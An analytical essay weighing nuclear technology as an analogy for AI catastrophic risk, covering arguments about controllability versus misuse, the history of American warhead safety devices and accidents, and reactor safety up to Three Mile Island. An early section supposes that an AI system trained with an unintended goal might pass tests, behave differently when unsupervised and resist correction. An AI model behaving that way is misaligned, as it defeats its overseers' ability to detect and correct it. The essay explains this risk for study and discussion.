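# The nuclear analogy and the case for AI catastrophic risk

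## The nuclear comparison and the two arguments drawn from it

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of many millions of deaths, up to human extinction. Researchers, executives and governments disagree widely about how large that chance is, and many of them cite nuclear technology, both weapons and power reactors, as a precedent.

The history of nuclear technology is used to support two opposing arguments about AI. The first is that people learn to handle dangerous inventions and will learn to handle AI. Engineers have spent eighty years making warheads harder to set off by accident and reactors less prone to failure, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The second is that an invention that can destroy ends up as a weapon, and good engineering gives its owner a better one. Within seven years of the discovery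 of fission in 1938, one government had destroyed two cities with it, and nine states now hold nuclear arsenals. Both sides have the history right, but they disagree about which part of it is relevant to AI, and therefore about which steps in each argument still hold when applied to software as it stands in late 2026.

### Two routes to catastrophe

People who take AI catastrophe seriously have two different mechanisms in mind, and the nuclear comparison fits them unequally well.

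Loss of control means harm from an AI system acting against the intentions of everyone responsible for it. The worry arises because developers train a large network on examples and rewards rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They then test the result, but a system can pass the tests and still behave differently in conditions the tests didn't cover. That may be a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could do serious damage in a system that writes software, operates other machines and works for long stretches without supervision. If training had left such a system with an unintended goal, it might also resist correction, since correction would stop it from reaching the goal. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

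Misuse means harm from a person or state that uses a working system to cause it. Nothing malfunctions. The usual examples are help with designing a pathogen and help with breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, puts both mechanisms under the heading of AI's resemblance to nuclear technology: autonomous agents that act without alignment, and the weaponisation of AI for biological or cyber attack. (Weaponisation here means turning an existing capability, whatever its builders made it for, into a means of deliberate harm.)

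Preventing loss of control does not automatically prevent misuse, since an obedient system also obeys a malicious owner. A developer can limit what customers do with a model by training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. But this training does not limit the developer, a government that takes over the model, or anyone who obtains the trained parameters and retrains them.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

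A nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 can split when a neutron strikes it. The split, called fission, releases energy and usually two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. Uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction is called fissile material, and it is the scarce ingredient of a bomb.

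Whether the reaction dies, holds steady or grows depends on one ratio, the effective multiplication factor k. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, defines it in terms of neutron generations:

k = neutrons that fission produces in one generation ÷ neutrons lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before

A population of N neutrons therefore becomes N × kⁿ after n generations. Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 as example values of k. Compounding turns these small differences in k into large differences in population. The last row of the table adds k = 2 as a rough approximation of a bomb.

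| k | Condition | 1,000 neutrons after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | subcritical | about 5 |
| 1.0 | critical | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | supercritical | about 117,000 |
| 2.0 | supercritical, far above 1 | about 10¹⁸ |

A reactor is "critical" during normal operation. *Criticality*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a reactor as critical when each fission releases enough neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. Operators hold k at 1 by moving neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core, raising it slightly above 1 to increase power and lowering it below 1 to shut down. They have time to do this because a small percentage of the neutrons emerge after the split, some of them minutes later, according to an Idaho National Laboratory glossary. As long as the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to sustain itself, power changes slowly enough for people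 and machinery to respond. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge at the moment of the split, can sustain it alone, power can climb too fast for the rods to follow.

A bomb designer wants k to stay below 1 until the bomb is used, then to rise as far above 1 as possible before the energy released blows the material apart and ends the reaction. If every fission led to two more, about eighty doublings would split as many nuclei as a kilogram of uranium-235 contains. Each generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty would take less than a millionth of a second.

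Nuclear reactors and bombs both depend on controlling the neutron multiplication factor, k, so a bomb is not a reactor that went out of control. The bomb arguably requires more control, because k has to stay low through years of storage and handling and then rise sharply at a chosen instant.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The optimistic argument, Argument A, goes like this:

- **A1.** People gain control over a dangerous technology as they gain experience with it.
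- **A2.** Nuclear technology shows this: bombs and reactors both became easier to control as engineers learned.
- **A3.** Markets speed the process up, because customers and investors reward products that work as intended (the writer Michael Nielsen's term is "market-supplied safety").
- **A4.** Advanced AI is a technology of the same kind, with customers and investors of the same kind.
- **A5.** So advanced AI will be controllable.
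- **A6.** So the catastrophic risk from AI is small.

The pessimistic argument, Argument B, starts from the capability and not from the engineers:

- **B1.** Once a destructive capability exists, somebody can make a weapon of it.
- **B2.** Nuclear technology shows this: the physics of fission became a bomb within a few years.
- **B3.** Better control does not prevent it, and makes the weapon more usable.
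- **B4.** Advanced AI will include capabilities destructive enough for a catastrophe.
- **B5.** So the catastrophic risk from AI is large, even if AI systems do exactly what their users want.

Someone could accept A1 to A5 and B1 to B4 without contradiction. AI might become easy to control and be dangerous partly for that reason. The two arguments conflict only in their conclusions, where each moves from a claim about control or capability to a claim about the total size of the risk. Each inference needs an unstated premise.

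A is missing the premise that loss of control makes up nearly all of the danger. Without it, A5 reduces only one part of the risk. B is missing a premise about the people who might use the weapon. "Somebody can make a weapon of it" establishes only a possibility. A large risk also requires somebody who wants to use the weapon on a catastrophic scale, who can get it, and whom no defence, law or threat of retaliation stops. The nuclear record is a problem for B here, because nuclear weapons have existed for eight decades and have gone unused for almost all of that time.

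### Controllability, reliability and the safety of bystanders

Much of the dispute comes from using "safe" for three separate properties. Controllability is how far a technology does what its holder intends and nothing else. Reliability is how consistently it performs its task across repeated use and unusual conditions. Safety for bystanders is how well people who neither hold the technology nor have any say in its use are protected from harm. This depends on what the holder wants as well as on how the technology behaves.

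In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts the bombing of Hiroshima with conventional bombing. In March 1945 the United States sent more than 300 B-29 bombers against Tokyo, and the firebombing killed more than 100,000 people. That August a single B-29 destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. The bomb was highly controllable, since the crew dropped it on the city they meant to attack and it exploded as its designers intended. One detonation is little evidence of reliability, but later designers worked hard on that too, and a modern warhead that works every time somebody orders its use would be both controllable and reliable. Neither property protects the people being bombed, who would be safer if the weapon failed.

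Control protects bystanders only when the holder does not want the harm. A warhead is safer for everyone nearby if it cannot go off in a plane crash or be detonated by a thief who lacks the code. So Argument A is correct that controllability provides some safety, but controllability protects people only from accidents and theft, not from the holder's own decisions.

For AI, this means that evidence for one property is easy to mistake for evidence for another. A model that follows instructions more faithfully than the last one is more controllable, and one that completes the same task 99 times in 100 instead of 90 is more reliable. Neither improvement shows that third parties are safer, unless the instructions were harmless or the model refuses harmful ones.

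### What an argument from analogy has to show

A2 and B2 are both arguments from analogy. They take a source case (nuclear technology), point to features it shares with a target (AI), and infer that the target will share another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) surveys philosophers' work on what separates good inferences of this kind from bad ones. The most natural way to judge them, counting similarities and subtracting differences, is close to useless. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, spin on their axes and in several cases have moons, and he concluded that they might well be inhabited. The similarities he listed were real but had little to do with what makes a planet habitable.

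Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) includes a table that lists ten features AI and nuclear weapons share and ten that belong only to AI. Klyman and Piliero judge the differences more important. They may be right, but that judgment cannot rest on the number of entries, which is the same in both columns.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, offered a better method in the 1960s. She separated the horizontal relations in an analogy, which are the resemblances between the two cases, from the vertical relations, which connect features within one case. Fission and AI are horizontally related because both are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A vertical relation connects features of nuclear technology to its becoming more controllable over time, and Hesse requires that connection to be causal. Paul Bartha's later account builds on the vertical relations and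 has two requirements. The shared features must be clearly connected to the result in the source case, here nuclear technology. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, AI, with no critical difference to prevent it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry finds Hesse's causal requirement too strict in general. Because lightning matched laboratory electricity in twelve other respects, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract it too. He had no causal explanation, but he had a strong correlation and could test the prediction by experiment. The nuclear comparison draws on a single history that nobody can rerun, so it has to rely almost entirely on a causal account.

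Applying the test to Argument A means asking why warheads and reactors became easier to control. If the reason was a settled physics that let designers calculate what a device would do, A holds only if AI has something comparable. If the reason was that accidents were visible and engineers learned from them, A holds only if AI accidents are visible and people survive them. Being powerful, new and dual-use did not make warheads and reactors easier to control. Applying the test to Argument B means asking why fission became a weapon. A wartime government wanted one, the physics made it possible, and the government could pay for the factories. B applies to AI to the extent that people who also want a weapon can use AI to cause comparable destruction with the means they have.

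It also follows that a difference can make an analogy stronger. Two of the ten differences in Klyman and Piliero's table are that AI is often openly available and that it is becoming much cheaper. Fissile material is neither, and its scarcity has held back the spread of the bomb. If AI has no such brake, the comparison understates the danger that B describes. The difference they stress most works in the same direction: nuclear programmes have a visible line between civil and military activity, whereas a model that helps chemists make drugs could also help somebody make a nerve agent. (They draw the nuclear line rather too sharply, since most power reactors run on enriched uranium as well, only less enriched than a bomb's.)

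Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, political scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, go further and call the whole comparison a trap. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear-technology analogy"), 苏 and 贾 (2025) argue that AI and nuclear technology are alike mainly in that each stood out from the other technologies of its day, which need not make them similar in other ways. They also argue that the dangers differ in kind. A nuclear regulator knows what the hazard is but may not know where it is, whereas nobody can say in advance what hazard AI will pose. This second point seriously weakens any argument that reasons directly from nuclear safety engineering to AI. It weakens B less, because not knowing what form a weapon will take is no evidence that there will not be one.

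It is much easier to show by analogy that an idea deserves investigation than to show how probable it is. The nuclear analogy can justify investigating whether AI might enter military arsenals, as the bomb did, or become as manageable as a reactor. But A6 and B5 are stronger conclusions about whether the risk is small or large, and a resemblance to nuclear technology cannot establish the size of that risk without a good deal of evidence about AI itself.

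### How the comparison has been used

The most famous use of the comparison is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023. It says that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

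The statement they signed ranks priorities. It gives no probability or mechanism, and it does not claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, putting the extinction risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, also drew encouragement from the nuclear case. He wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed, and he cited the world's success in cooperating against nuclear war as a model for the effort that AI would need.

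Some specialists in nuclear security disliked the comparison. *Today’s AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), calls it misleadingly simple because it borrows the early Cold War image of a sudden, all-or-nothing exchange. The article proposes nuclear winter as a better image, with slow and uncertain effects cascading through the systems that societies depend on. The objection is more about how a catastrophe would unfold than how likely it is, but it matters for Argument A because people learn from failures they can recognise as failures.

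Scholars have mostly used the nuclear case instead as a source of ideas about AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Hatz searched two large citation databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language articles and reports, and then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, engaged with a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and made recommendations.

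She sorts the 43 into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** How societies first tried to control a transformative technology, including the failed American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under an international authority.
- **International security.** Arms races, deterrence and strategy. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects.
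- **International institutions and agreements.** Chiefly whether AI needs a counterpart to the IAEA, and whether inspectors could verify a treaty by tracking specialised chips as they track uranium.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** What AI regulators could take from nuclear licensing, liability law and incident reporting.

Critics of this literature usually reply that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology used, like electricity, across most of the economy. Hatz answers that the analogy can be useful without close similarity. It gives people a vocabulary for describing strategic problems and for saying precisely how the AI version differs. Failures in nuclear policy serve as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a rival could see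 an AI agreement the same way. She points out that dissimilarity can even help with these warnings, since finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The analogy also makes it possible to discuss drastic proposals, because serious people once discussed equally drastic ones for nuclear weapons.

This defence is persuasive within limits. Hatz's criteria favour authors who had already decided to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so a review of their work was likely to find the exercise worthwhile. More importantly, she defends the analogy as a tool for thinking about policy, and a vocabulary or a warning can be useful whether or not AI turns out like fission. Her defence does not support Arguments A and B, because they are predictions from the nuclear record and fail if the causes behind that record are missing in AI.

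## How control over nuclear weapons improved

Argument A begins from the premise that people gain control over a dangerous technology as they gain experience with it. For American weapon designers, control over a bomb means that it always detonates on its target when the president orders it and never detonates at any other time. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on the arsenal, gives the insiders' name for this requirement, the "always/never rule".

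The two requirements conflict because a switch that blocks a stray firing signal can also jam and block a real one. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, describes an early dispute over this in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. In the late 1950s engineers at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, wanted missile warheads to carry a sensor that would complete the arming circuit only after launch. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Sandia also hurt its case by calling the sensors "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that published a declassified history by the former Sandia official William Stevens.

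### From separate cores to sealed warheads

The earliest design was the safest against accidental nuclear explosions. The fissile core travelled separately from the rest of the bomb, and the crew inserted it shortly before use, often in flight. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because the weapon was incomplete until someone assembled it. When a bomber carrying an atomic bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, the core had not been inserted, so a nuclear explosion was impossible.

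By the late 1950s the American government feared a surprise attack that would leave no time to assemble weapons. Designers moved to the "sealed pit", in which the fissile core sits permanently inside the shell of high explosive that compresses it. These weapons relied on electrical switches for the protection that had come from keeping the core separate from the explosive. For a time, American weapons became less safe in an accident, even though engineers were gaining experience and still knew how to build the safer kind. The armed forces accepted the added risk because they wanted weapons that were ready for immediate use.

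### The accidents

Between 1950 and 1980 the United States had 32 officially recorded accidents with nuclear weapons. None produced even a partial nuclear explosion.

The closest call came on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each (4 million tons of TNT) fell out. The plane was on airborne alert, a programme that kept loaded bombers in the air around the clock. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reconstructs what happened to one of the bombs from Sandia's internal records. As the bomb bay twisted, it pulled out a pin that should have stopped the bomb from arming. The bomb's generator started as it fell away from the plane, then pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. On impact, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The ready/safe switch, which the crew operated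 from the cockpit, blocked the signal because it was still set to "safe".

The second bomb's parachute did not open, and it broke up on impact. Sandia's own accounts disagree about whether its high explosive went off.

The switch that held was unreliable. A small motor turned it when 28 volts arrived from the aircraft, and a short circuit could supply the same voltage. A crew member could also bump the control or play with it out of boredom. Sandia's engineers knew of about thirty cases of such switches moving unintentionally. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, Sandia engineer Parker Jones concluded eight years after the accident that this type of bomb had never been safe enough for airborne alert. The alert flights had continued for most of those eight years.

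On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven airmen. One bomb sank in the Mediterranean, where the Navy recovered it in April. Another landed by parachute, fairly intact. The high explosive in the other two detonated on impact and scattered radioactive material, and American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. According to Loeber's *Building the Bombs* (2002), the high explosive in all four of its bombs detonated.

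Loeber credits one-point safety with preventing a nuclear explosion in both places. A bomb of this kind works only if its explosive ignites at many points at once and squeezes the core evenly. A crash or fire that sets off the explosive normally does so at one point. Designers make a weapon one-point safe by shaping the core and explosive so that a detonation starting at any single point yields practically nothing. Today's standard is that such a detonation must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. Wellerstein notes that some earlier American designs fell short of this standard and would have carried a real risk of a nuclear yield in the same crash.

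The government ended airborne alert the day after Thule. The last accident on the official list happened twelve years later at Damascus, Arkansas. On 19 September 1980 a repairman in a Titan II missile silo dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded. The blast killed one man and threw the missile through the silo door, but the warhead stayed intact and leaked no radioactive material. Damascus did less to change warhead design than earlier accidents had. A Sandia National Laboratories presentation names Goldsboro, Palomares, Thule and a 1964 accident at Bunker Hill, Indiana, as the four accidents that led to change. By 1980 Sandia already had a better safety system in production, and the Air Force retired the Titan II within the decade.

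### One in a million

An early Pentagon study argued that the public would tolerate an accidental nuclear explosion about as often as a major natural disaster. It therefore proposed limiting the annual chance of one to 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. Another study estimated that with the weapons loaded on aircraft, the chance of an accidental explosion in any decade was 1 in 5 for hydrogen bombs and 100 percent for atomic bombs, though the atomic bomb estimate proved far too high.

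By the late 1960s, different agencies were calculating the odds in different ways. Some started from the assumption that an accident had happened, while others counted the accident's own improbability in the weapon's favour. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set a common standard. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces his limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation:

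- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling, before it receives the signal to arm;
- one in a million per accident, before it receives that signal;
- one in a thousand after the signal, for a detonation that would endanger the aircraft delivering the bomb.

Walske also made one-point safety compulsory. The Pentagon still applies the first two limits almost word for word.

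No laboratory can crash a million warheads to check such a figure, and the accident record is far too short to confirm it. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a one-in-twenty chance of a nuclear explosion, the United States would still have had about a one-in-five chance of getting through them all without one. The actual record is even weaker evidence of safety than this calculation implies, because many of the bombs in the early accidents had no nuclear core.

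Sandia set up a safety department in 1968 to look for another way. Its engineers began by burning and crushing weapon parts to see what happened. Earlier safety calculations had assumed that the damage in an accident would disable the weapon, either through a short circuit or because solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. In the tests, circuit boards melted and formed new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impact forced switches closed. The department mounted the charred hardware on boards and showed it to Sandia's managers and visiting officials.

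Within two years it had worked out a different approach, enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS). Since nobody can foresee every accident, the engineers stopped trying to calculate what each one would do to the whole weapon. Instead, they put the parts that trigger the explosion behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, and designed a few components to fail predictably. A "strong link" is a rugged mechanical switch in that barrier. It opens the path only when it receives a particular pattern, often 24 pulses long, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Most strong links lock permanently after one wrong pulse. A "weak link" is a part that the weapon needs to explode and that fails early in a fire, such as a capacitor made with plastic that melts at a fairly low temperature. By the time a fire can breach the barrier, the weak link has failed and the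 weapon cannot explode.

Most warheads with ENDS have two strong links of different types. If each safety subsystem fails in one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The result depends heavily on the two subsystems failing independently. If one in a hundred of the accidents that defeat the first subsystem also defeats the second, the combined chance is about one in 100,000, ten times worse than the target. At Goldsboro, a single event, the break-up of the plane and the fall that followed, defeated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms.

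Insensitive high explosive reduces the risk that an accident will spread plutonium. It is much harder to set off by shock or heat than ordinary explosive, so a bomb that used it would probably not have scattered its core across a Spanish field. It is also heavier and bulkier, which rules it out for some missile warheads. In early 1990, only about a quarter of the American stockpile had it.

### Coded locks

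A strong link cannot stop a soldier who has the means to arm the bomb and decides to do it. By 1960 the United States was placing large numbers of weapons overseas, some at bases where allied troops were about to train on them, and officials worried that somebody would use one without the president's approval. Sandia developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that blocks the arming signal until someone enters the right code. Later versions shut down after a set number of wrong guesses. The Air Force received the first PALs in 1961, for the Jupiter missile, and in June 1962 the Kennedy administration ordered them for all land-based nuclear weapons in Europe.

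Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, give the president more control over the weapons and everyone else who handles them less. They also made it more acceptable to keep thousands of warheads close to a possible front line.

### Slow adoption

The safer design was slow to reach weapons in service. The first weapon with full ENDS, a version of the B61 bomb, entered service in 1977, sixteen years after Goldsboro. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, had written to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be refitted or retired. Stevens recalled that the response was mostly delay, along with anger from senior defence officials who took the burned boards as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

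As late as 1990, only half of the stockpile had ENDS. That year *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a report to Congress by three physicists (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), noted that the government had temporarily removed one type of short-range missile from its alert bombers because of the danger of an accident. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney soon made the peacetime ban permanent, after leaks to the press and a senator's intervention had forced a decision. Most weapons then in the stockpile would have to be modified or retired to meet modern standards, according to *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of the panel's findings.

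Much of the improvement came from retiring less safe weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), the Los Alamos Study Group concluded that the weapons the United States planned to keep had full protection against an accidental nuclear explosion, even though the group campaigns against nuclear weapons. That may have been slightly too favorable, since Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links, and no room for them. But at a 2012 workshop, few specialists expressed much concern about the safety of existing warheads. They worried more about cost, command and control, and security against cyberattack.

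Skill can also fade. American laboratories designed no new weapons between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s. Weaver reports that when work began on an updated warhead, the new engineers had to track down the reasons for their predecessors' choices.

### The dispute over organisations

Social scientists disagree about whether organisations can learn to be safe. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people work with dangerous equipment for years and very rarely have a serious accident. Their school, known as high-reliability theory, attributed this record to leaders who make safety a priority, backup systems, constant training and habits of learning from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that in some systems the parts interact in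 ways nobody can fully foresee, and one failure sets off the next before anybody can step in. He concluded that such systems will eventually have a serious accident, however good their staff.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found enough close calls in the records of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, that he mostly sided with Perrow. Nuclear weapons had seemed to support the optimists strongly, since no accident had ever led to a nuclear explosion or a war.

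The B-52 crash at Thule is one of Sagan's best examples, because a safety measure created the danger. The plane had been circling to keep watch on the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a fault in the radar from an attack. If it had hit the base, or one of its bombs had exploded there, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane, roughly as they would have in a Soviet attack. Sagan also doubted that organisations learn much from near misses, since whoever reports one may get the blame.

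La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said his group had described how certain organisations avoided serious failures for long periods, but had never promised that other organisations could do the same, or that any could do so forever.

The history of warhead safety partly supports both the high-reliability school and Sagan. Sandia's safety department questioned old assumptions, tested them and redesigned the hardware, as the high-reliability school would recommend. But the military took more than two decades to fit the new hardware to half of its weapons, and some officials treated the evidence as an insult, as Sagan would have expected. If one of the remaining weapons had exploded during those decades, the same history would now be a standard example of an organisation that learned too late. Safety did improve through learning, but the country also had to rely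 on luck while it waited for the changes. Stevens, who worked on the problem for some thirty years, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

### Two predictions

Control also means knowing what a weapon will do when someone uses it deliberately, and the designers' early record on this was mixed. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. The reaction would spread only if the fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot air lost it. They correctly calculated that the losses would always be larger.

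The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, while the bomb's designers had expected about 6. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, attributes the error to the lithium-7 in the fuel. The designers believed that only the other form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 produced tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they had expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused an unknown number of deaths.

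Both teams were among the best in the world, but the 1946 group could make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses and still find that a fire in the atmosphere would go out. The Bravo designers had treated one reaction as irrelevant, so care with the reactions they did count would not have prevented their error. After Bravo, designers knew about lithium-7 and could predict yields better, whereas a mistake about the atmosphere would have left nobody alive to learn from it.

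### More weapons, each of them safer

Making each weapon safer does not necessarily make a country's arsenal safer, because the number of weapons matters too:

expected accidents per year = number of weapons × accidents per weapon per year

An arsenal of 1,000 weapons with one accident for every 10,000 weapon-years would have an expected 0.1 accidents a year, or one a decade. If each weapon became ten times safer but the arsenal grew to 30,000, the expected number would triple to 0.3 a year.

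By the government's declassified counts, the American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to about 18,600 in 1960 and peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Because there were a hundred times as many weapons, each had to become a hundred times less likely to have an accident just to keep the expected number of accidents from rising.

The actual record was better than the invented example. Of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list, 19 happened in the 1950s. The table compares the accidents with a rough number of warhead-years, which is the sum of the declassified year-end warhead counts.

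| Period | Average stockpile | Accidents | Accidents per year | Warhead-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | about 3,600 | 19 | 1.9 | about 1,900 |
| 1960–1980 | about 26,700 | 13 | 0.6 | about 43,000 |

Accidents per warhead fell more than twentyfold, so the number of accidents fell even as the stockpile grew. This is good evidence for Argument A, though little of the decline can be due to strong links and weak links, which entered service only in 1977 and do nothing to stop a plane from crashing. The end of airborne alert and the move from bombers to missiles, which mostly sit still, must each account for a good part of the decline. But the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear explosion may well have risen around 1960 while the number of accidents was falling, because many of the bombs in the accidents of the 1950s could not have produced a nuclear explosion, whereas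 the Goldsboro bomb could have.

The premise that control improves with experience therefore holds for nuclear weapons, if control means the owner's control of each device. An American warhead today is much less likely than one from 1961 to explode in a fire or a crash, or in the hands of someone without the code. These improvements did not limit the number or power of the warheads the government built. Each Goldsboro bomb was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and later safeguards would have worked equally well on a smaller or larger weapon. The stockpile shrank by nearly nine-tenths from its peak, to 3,748 warheads in 2023, because governments signed treaties, the Cold War ended and presidents chose to retire weapons.

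The safeguards also do not constrain the decision to use a weapon, which American policy gives to the president alone. Once the president gives the order, the crew enters the code and the strong links open.

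## How nuclear reactors became safer

Power reactors are a fairer test of Argument A than warheads. No operator wants a meltdown, so whatever gives operators more control over the plant also protects people living nearby. Reactors have become safer since the 1970s, but much of the improvement followed three accidents.

### Delayed neutrons

The multiplication factor k never stays at exactly 1. When it drifts, the speed at which power changes depends on how long a generation of neutrons lasts:

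power after t seconds = starting power × e^((k − 1) × t/ℓ)

Here ℓ is the average time from one generation to the next. Suppose k rises to 1.001 and every neutron is prompt, with a generation time of 0.0001 seconds. After one second, the exponent is 10 and power has grown about 22,000-fold. The *Lecture 19 notes* from an engineering course at Brigham Young University also work the example with a generation time of 0.00021 seconds, which gives 117-fold growth in a second. That is still far too fast for anyone to control.

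Delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation enough to make a reactor steerable. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on Canadian reactors, puts their share at 0.65% for uranium-235. They come from the fragments of split nuclei, after almost 13 seconds on average. Averaging over all the neutrons gives:

ℓ = 0.9935 × 0.0001 s + 0.0065 × 13 s ≈ 0.085 s

With k still at 1.001, power now grows by about 1.2% per second and doubles in about a minute. Control rods and human operators can keep up with that.

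The averaging stops working once k passes about 1.0065, the point at which prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction. Engineers call this state prompt critical. In its training material, the IAEA warns against entering it uncontrolled, but notes that operators of one type of research reactor, the TRIGA, do so deliberately to produce short pulses. The TRIGA's fuel is designed so that the reaction weakens as the fuel heats up, which ends each pulse almost at once.

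### Feedback, leftover heat and containment

The TRIGA's fuel provides extremely strong negative feedback, in which a rise in power causes changes that push power back down. Most power reactors have negative feedback too. Uranium-238, which makes up most of their fuel, absorbs more neutrons when it is hot. The cooling water usually helps as well, because it is also the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 easily. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction fades.

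None of this removes the heat that the fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction stops. The fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and release energy as they decay. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 200 at the moment of shutdown and about 15 a day later, which is enough to melt the fuel if no water reaches it.

Designers protect against meltdowns in two main ways. Containment is a thick, airtight building of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in if the fuel melts. Passive cooling removes heat by gravity and natural circulation, without pumps. The AP1000, an American design now running in China and the United States, has a large water tank above the reactor and can cool itself for three days without electricity or action by the operators.

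### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut down automatically within about ten seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

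The operators did not know that the valve was still open. An indicator light had gone out, which they took to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut the flow because a gauge reading led them to think the system held too much water, which they had been trained to fear. Steam bubbles were pushing the water level up at the gauge while the core was losing water.

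The metal tubes around the fuel overheated. They contain zirconium, which reacts rapidly with steam above about 1,230 °C and gives off hydrogen, as *Nuclear Reactions* explains. By the time a supervisor from the next shift guessed the cause and closed a backup valve, it was too late to save much of the core, and about half of it melted. The containment held in almost all the radioactive material, and the average dose to people nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray.

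Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also cut the flow of emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was at low power, so little happened. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

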